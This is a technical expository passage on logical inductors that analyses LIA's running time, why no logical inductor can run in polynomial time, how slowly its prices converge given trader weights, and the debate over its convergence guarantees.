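LIA's running time also has an upper limit. A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins. LIA's price search, as written, runs until it succeeds. But a program can compute a bound on K from the traders' formulas, much as it computes C_n, and this gives a grid fine enough to contain a suitable price list, so the search has a known maximum length. The time limits, the budgets and the truth assignments also have known maximums.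 LIA is therefore primitive recursive if its deductive process is, which is the case when D_n consists of the theorems with proofs of at most n characters. This limit is weak, since primitive recursive functions can grow much faster than 2^(n^c).

### Why no logical inductor runs in polynomial time

A better algorithm might avoid much of this work, but no logical inductor can compute its day-n prices in time polynomial in n. This follows from Garrabrant and colleagues' definitions if the deductive process eventually proves every theorem of arithmetic, though they do not state it as a theorem.

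Suppose a program computes a market's day-n prices in polynomial time. An efficient trader could then run that program and bet on the sentences χ_n, each of which is true exactly when its own day-n price is below 0.50. On day n, the trader does the following:

- It checks whether the deductive process has settled its earlier bets, spending at most n steps on each. If a bet may still be open, it orders nothing.
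- Otherwise, it runs the market's program to find the day's price for χ_n.
- If the price is below 0.50, it buys one share, since χ_n is then true. If not, it sells one share, since χ_n is then false.

Every bet gains at least 0.50 once the deductive process settles it. Until then, the trader can lose at most 0.50 on it in any plausible world. The deductive process settles every χ_n eventually, because running the market's program shows which side of 0.50 the price is on. The trader therefore keeps placing new bets, and its gains have no upper limit. Because its holdings are also never worth less than −0.50, it exploits the market.

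The trader is efficient. It must determine on which earlier days it bet, which it can do in polynomial time by repeating its earlier checks. Its order is also continuous, because the trader has already computed the price and submits a fixed number of shares.

The same trader could run the market's program for at most n^c steps and order nothing if the program has not finished. If the program finished within n^c steps on infinitely many days, the trader would still exploit the market. So for any c, any program that computes a logical inductor's prices takes more than n^c steps to price χ_n on all but finitely many days.

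Only the exact price is hard to compute. In a logical inductor, the price of χ_n tends to 0.50, so a program that always answers 0.50 is within 0.01 of the price on all but finitely many days. This approximation doesn't help the trader, which has to determine whether the price is below 0.50. Publishing rounded prices doesn't save the market time either, because the rounded prices form a different market with its own sentences χ_n.

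Publishing old prices doesn't work either. Suppose a market on day n repeats the latest LIA price list that a program can finish computing within n steps. This market runs in polynomial time, but its lists cover few sentences, and all others have price 0. Each day, a trader can find a simple true equation that isn't on the list, buy a share of it at price 0, and gain 1.

### Giving the traders a different time limit

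The argument above also works for other time bounds. For example, a market that resists only linear-time traders could not run in linear time itself. The trader would bet only on days 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that the time it spends repeating earlier checks stays linear in n.

A market can also resist slower traders without being built for them. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, the prices of any logical inductor on days 2^(2^n) (days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on) form a logical inductor against traders that run in exponential time. The deductive process is also restricted to those days.

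Suppose an exponential-time trader takes 2^(n²) steps to write its nth order. Its fifth order takes about 34 million steps, but the fifth price list comes from day 2^32, or about day 4.3 billion. An efficient trader in the original market therefore has time to run the exponential-time trader's program on the selected days, and it can order nothing on other days. If the exponential-time trader exploited the selected prices, the efficient trader would exploit the original market, which is impossible.

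Skipping days does not reduce the computation, since LIA must still work through 4.3 billion days to produce the fifth of these price lists. The converse of the result fails, because the prices on the skipped days could be arbitrary and might not converge.

### Betting on bits at fixed odds

Listing all efficient strategies adds little running time in a related problem where nobody has to find prices. The problem comes from the theory of resource-bounded measure, which grew out of work by Schnorr, Lutz, Ambos-Spies and others. A strategy bets on the bits of a sequence at even odds, without borrowing, and succeeds if its capital has no upper limit. In *Feasible analysis, randomness, and base invariance*, Figueira and Nies (2013) consider the strategies whose capital after n bits can be computed in at most a constant multiple of t(n) steps, and they call a sequence t(n)-random if none of these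 strategies succeeds on it.

A single strategy can succeed wherever any strategy that takes n^c steps does. As in LIA, a program builds this strategy by listing all programs with a time limit, giving each a budget, and adding them with fixed weights.

A list of strategies for betting on bits needs only one comparison per bit instead of a budget rule. Each program on the list is supposed to compute the capital of some strategy. Suppose a program outputs a capital of 1 now, 1.50 if the next bit is 0, and 0.90 if it is 1. At even odds, the two possible next values can add up to at most 2, twice the current capital, but here they add up to 2.40. The list then ignores these values and leaves the capital at 1. There are no plausible worlds to check, because each bit is known before the next bet.

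If the strategies on the list take n^c steps, the combined strategy takes at most a constant multiple of n^(c+3) × log n steps, which is less than n^(c+4) for large n. Listing all the traders therefore multiplies the running time by about n³. For example, if the strategies on the list take n² steps, the combined one takes at most a constant multiple of n^5 × log n steps.

Covering all polynomial-time strategies at once takes slightly more than polynomial time. *Closure of resource-bounded randomness notions under polynomial time permutations* (2017) uses a strategy that bets only on the odd-numbered bits and runs in a multiple of n^(log n) steps. Up to a constant factor, it does at least as well as any polynomial-time strategy that bets only on those bits. With base-2 logarithms, n^(log n) reaches 2^100 at n = 1,024, while the price search in the toy example reached that number on day 10.

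No polynomial-time strategy can cover all the others, for much the same reason that no program can compute Solomonoff's mixture. For any polynomial-time strategy, there is a sequence in which each bit is the one that leaves the strategy with less capital. The strategy never gains on this sequence, but another polynomial-time strategy can compute the sequence and double its money on each bit. A similar argument using the sentences χ_n shows that no logical inductor runs in polynomial time.

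To build a sequence on which no listed strategy succeeds, a program only has to compare the combined strategy's capital after a 0 and after a 1. But LIA can't choose which sentences are true and has to search for prices. Figueira and Nies use such sequences to construct an absolutely normal number, meaning that in every base, each block of digits appears as often as it would in random digits. They prove that n^4-randomness in any one base is enough for absolute normality, so a program can compute the number in polynomial time.

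## What listing all traders adds to slow convergence

Besides the work LIA does each day, its prices take time to become good. The limit on a trader's worth, 3 × 2^(k+b) for the trader at place k with budget b, gives an estimate of how many days this takes, because a trader that profits from a bad price moves closer to its limit each day the price stays bad. Garrabrant and colleagues don't calculate these waiting times, so the numbers here are worked out from that limit.

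### From a limit on profit to a limit on days

Suppose an efficient program can write a new theorem φ_n every day, and the proof appears the next day. The trader at place 20 in the list buys one share of φ_n at prices up to 0.90 and reduces its order to zero as the price rises to 0.95. It gains at least 0.10 whenever the price is 0.90 or less. It is never down by more than 0.95, so a budget of 1 never restricts it. Its total gain is limited to 3 × 2^21, or about 6.3 million. The price can therefore be 0.90 or less on at most about 63 million days, or about 172,000 years.

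A second trader starts with 1 unit of its own money and spends half its money on each day's sentence, under the same price rule. At a price of 0.90, its money grows by a factor of 1 + 0.50 × 0.10/0.90 = 19/18 a day, and at lower prices it grows faster. At 0.90, it would pass 6.3 million after about 290 days.

| Place k (budget 1) | Limit on worth | Days at 0.90, one share a day | Days at 0.90, half its money a day |
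|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 120 | 47 |
| 20 | 6.3 million | 63 million | 290 |
| 100 | 7.6 × 10^30 | 7.6 × 10^31 | 1,315 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 × 10^301 | 6.4 × 10^302 | 12,850 |

The last column is about 20 + 13 × (k + b) days. Moving a trader one place down the list doubles the wait if it buys one share a day, but adds only 13 days if it compounds. In Hedge and Solomonoff's mixture, the penalty for a small weight likewise grows only with the logarithm of 1/weight.

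An efficient program can write the compounding strategy. It can assume that every earlier sentence was true and calculate its money from past prices, so it doesn't have to check any proofs. This adds a few lines to the formula each day. To turn money into shares, the formula has to divide by the price, but the only reciprocal allowed is 1/max(1, x). It can use 2/max(1, 2p), which equals 1/p when the price p is at least 0.50. Below 0.50, the formula buys fewer shares than half the money could pay for, which is still safe.

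### Who pays for a bad price

These are worst cases. If nobody else trades the sentences φ_n, all the copies of the trader at place 20 place the same orders, so together they buy 2^(-20) of a share a day. At a price of 0.90, this purchase could gain about 9.5 × 10^(-8), more than the price setter allows from day 24 on, so the price is above 0.90 within five days of the trader's start.

The price can stay low for longer only if other traders sell. Suppose the trader at place 1 sells 2^(-19) of a share every day. Its weight is 1/2, so its order exactly cancels the purchase at prices up to 0.90. All of these prices then pass the price setter's test, and the price stays at 0.90 if the search tries that price first. The seller loses 0.10 × 2^(-19) a day, so its copy with a budget of 1 lasts about 5.2 million days, or 14,000 years. After that, only half of the sale is left and the price has to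 rise.

A buyer that reinvests its gains would outgrow this seller, since the buyer's money doubles at least every 13 days while the price is 0.90 or less. A seller that raised its order by a factor of 19/18 a day to keep up would use up a budget of 1 in about 230 days.

For the price to stay low for close to 63 million days, nearly all of the other traders' money would have to go into such sales, in amounts just large enough to cancel the purchases. The construction doesn't rule this out, but a trader that sells carelessly soon can sell very little. If trader B, at place 2, sells two shares a day from day 2 while the price is 0, it has lost 36 by the time the trader at place 20 starts, and its remaining copies sell at most 2^(-37) of a share in total.

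### What compounding depends on

The compounding trader is a different program from the one that buys a single share, so it has its own, probably later, place in the list. It still gives the shorter wait if it is in the first 4.5 million places.

The trader's first stake also has to come when LIA starts letting it trade. Suppose the program at place 100 counts its winnings from day 1, when LIA still ignores its orders. If the price has been 0.90 all along, on day 100 the program acts as though it had 211 and stakes about 106. It then needs a budget of 106 instead of 1, and waits about 2,560 days instead of about 1,315.

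The sentences must also be reliably true. If only 95% of them are, with no pattern in the exceptions, the Kelly rule recommends staking half at a price of 0.90. But the trader then loses half its money one time in twenty, and it takes about 940 days on average to reach the limit for place 20. Smaller errors take longer to correct. If the market prices "this digit is a 7" at 0.09 instead of 0.10 each day, and each digit becomes known the next day, a Kelly bettor at place 20 needs about 26,500 days, or 73 years, to reach the limit.

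### Late starts and slow proofs

The trader at place k starts on day k. If LIA lists programs in order of length, an L-bit program starts on about day 2^L, and a 100-bit program starts after more than 10^30 days. Pairing programs with time limits moves even the first ten-bit program to place 524,800, so it starts after more than 1,400 years. Under the paper's weights, bad prices could persist for another 6.7 million days after a compounding trader at that place starts.

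Most of this delay comes from the particular schedule and weights. If LIA starts the first 2^n traders by day n, the ten-bit program starts on day 20. Giving the trader at place k a weight of 1/(k(k+1)) cuts the compounding wait to about 520 days. The faster schedule makes LIA do more work each day, though, because it runs about a million traders instead of 20 on day 20.

Changing when traders start can't shorten the delay that slow proofs cause. If each proof takes 100 days, a trader that stakes half its money and waits for the proof can do so only once every 100 days, so the 290 rounds take 29,000 days. If the proof of φ_n appears on day 2n, the day number of each purchase is twice that of the previous one. A trader that starts on day 20 makes its 290th purchase on about day 2 × 10^88. The trader that buys one share at a time would reach its limit on a day whose number has about 19 million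 digits. The price can be low on any number of the days when the trader's money is tied up.

Checking for proofs can add even more delay, as it does for the earlier trader that Garrabrant and colleagues allow only n steps per check on day n. Suppose this trader needs 2^m steps to find out what the deductive process had output by day m. Suppose also that each proof appears the day after the purchase, and that the trader buys again as soon as it finds the proof. If it first buys on day 1, its next purchases come on days 4, 32 and 2^33, which is about 8.6 billion. The purchase after that comes on a day whose number has more than 2 billion digits.

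*Logical Induction* notes that it uses such traders to keep its proofs simple, and that a cleverer trader could exploit the market faster. A cleverer trader could assume that the sentences are true, as the compounding trader does, or sell its shares once their price has risen, which frees the money without any proof.

### A bound that no program can compute

Better weights, earlier starts and cleverer traders all speed up convergence, but none of them can make the time it takes predictable. Suppose a function f assigns a day f(φ, ε) to every sentence φ and every ε > 0, and whenever the axioms prove φ, its price always stays above 1 − ε after that day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no program can compute such a function for any logical inductor whose axioms are strong enough to describe what programs do, as the axioms of arithmetic are.

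If a program could compute f, another program could decide whether the axioms prove a given sentence φ by running two searches side by side:

- The first looks for a proof of φ and answers yes if it finds one.
- The second looks for whole numbers n and b such that n is greater than f(φ, 1/b) but the price of φ on day n is at most 1 − 1/b. If it finds such a pair, it answers no.

If the axioms prove φ, the first search ends with a yes, and the second can't find anything because of how f is defined. If the axioms don't prove φ, the first search finds nothing. In a logical inductor, the price of an unprovable sentence tends to a limit below 1, so for some b the price stays below 1 − 1/b from some day on, and the second search ends with a no. Either way the program gives the right answer, which is impossible, because no program can decide what such axioms prove.

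For example, suppose f(φ, 0.01) is one million. If the price of φ is 0.97 on day 1,000,001, the axioms don't prove φ. If the price is 0.995, the axioms may or may not prove φ, and the second search has to continue with smaller values of ε and later days.

This limit does not come from listing traders. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe a trivial reasoner that has no traders and gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof, then probability 1. The time it needs to find a proof is also uncomputable. If a program could compute how long the reasoner needs for φ, it could run the reasoner for that long and check whether it had found a proof, but no program can decide provability for every sentence.

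The limit on a trader's worth, by contrast, is easy to compute. The two facts are compatible because the example's 290 days are a count of bad days, which can fall at any time. The example also assumes that every sentence is a theorem with a proof one day away. For an arbitrary sentence, nobody can compute when a proof will appear, or whether one exists.

### What a day measures

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor learns a list of theorems "in a timely manner" if, for every ε, there is a day N after which the price of φ_n on day n is within ε of 1. The market would price φ_n well on day n even if its proof took a billion years to appear, but only for n beyond N, and the definition puts no limit on how large N can be.

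*Logical Induction* calls checking the nth sentence on the nth day a rather arbitrary choice. If an efficient program can write the sequence φ_n, another can write φ_(2n) or φ_(n²), and the theorem applies to those sequences too. From some day on, the market prices φ_(n²) well on day n, so if day 1,000 is late enough, the market prices the millionth sentence well by then. Each sequence involves a different trader, with its own position in the list of traders and its own delay before the market prices that sequence well.

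The earlier result that the prices on days 2^(2^n) form a logical inductor against exponential-time traders gives a much stronger example of this. Suppose someone runs LIA and publishes only the price lists from those days, numbered in order. The wait of 63 million days would be over by the fifth list, and the wait of 7.6 × 10^31 days by the seventh. The computer would still have done the same work, so a convergence rate in days means little unless the work per day is also given.

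A fairer measure would be the total number of steps before the prices are accurate to within some ε. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to settle. They leave the exact form of this trade-off as an open problem.

### Objections to the guarantee

One critic of the 2016 paper objects that its criterion covers only whether a trader can make unlimited profit, not how quickly the market stops it. The paper's results therefore hold for one pattern at a time. Suppose a market learns pattern 1 on day 2, pattern 2 on day 4, and pattern i on day 2^i. It eventually learns every pattern, but on any given day infinitely many remain unlearned. This is called pointwise convergence. Uniform convergence would require a single day by which the market had learned them all.

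The critic also objects to the arbitrary order of the traders. If LIA stopped adding traders after day 10^100, the market would no longer meet the criterion, but nobody would ever see a difference in its prices. The critic compares LIA to finding a root of a function by trying all the rational numbers in some arbitrary order. That method eventually gets as close to the root as one likes, but Newton's method uses the function's slope to get there in a few steps.

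Defenders reply that uniform convergence is too much to ask of any method. If two hypotheses make the same predictions until day one million, no method can tell them apart before then. A market also can't put the same limit on every trader's profits, because a trader's program may contain facts that are hard to compute. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 sentences is true, and no efficient program can find out which. The true one will have a price of about 0.001, and a trader with the answer written into its program can multiply its money by about 1,000. With enough sentences, it can multiply its money by any amount.

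We can ask for a separate profit limit for each trader, and LIA has one. Writing one of 1,000 possible answers into a program adds about 10 bits to its length. If a program's weight halves with each extra bit, those 10 bits raise its profit limit by a factor of 1,024, which is about what the answer is worth.

This reply defends LIA better than it defends the criterion. A market can meet the criterion and still have nonsense prices for any finite number of days, so we can't infer anything about an algorithm's prices this year from the fact that it is a logical inductor. But LIA's limits on traders' profits apply from the first day. If LIA stopped adding traders after the Nth, those limits would still hold for the first N traders, although the theorems about all efficient traders would not.

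The defenders answer the complaint about the order by proposing to list traders by program length or to start with ones suited to the problem. They point to structural risk minimization, a method from statistical learning theory that also works through an infinite series of hypotheses. For example, it fits a curve to data by considering straight lines, then quadratics, then cubics, and picking the degree that minimizes the error on the data plus a penalty for flexibility. Its guarantees hold for any such series but are weak for hypotheses that come late. It works well with polynomials because most curves people want to fit are fairly smooth.

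The critic answers that a theorem about prediction error justifies the order in structural risk minimization. The theorem gives a penalty that depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of data points that a class of hypotheses can label in every possible way. Simpler classes therefore have a provable advantage when data is limited. No comparable theorem shows that short trading programs are the useful ones.

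Defenders reply that one can apply the method to any list of hypotheses by letting the nth class contain the first n of them, and that the order is then as arbitrary as LIA's. The penalty then grows slowly, because n hypotheses can produce every possible labeling of at most log₂ n points, which is fewer than 20 points for the first million hypotheses.

Both sides agree that LIA's performance with a good order of traders is what matters in practice, but neither has a result about it. Even the choice of programming language might matter. Solomonoff's error bound changes only by a constant from one universal language to another, but the defenders don't know whether LIA's prices would be similar under different languages, partly because translating a program also changes its running time.
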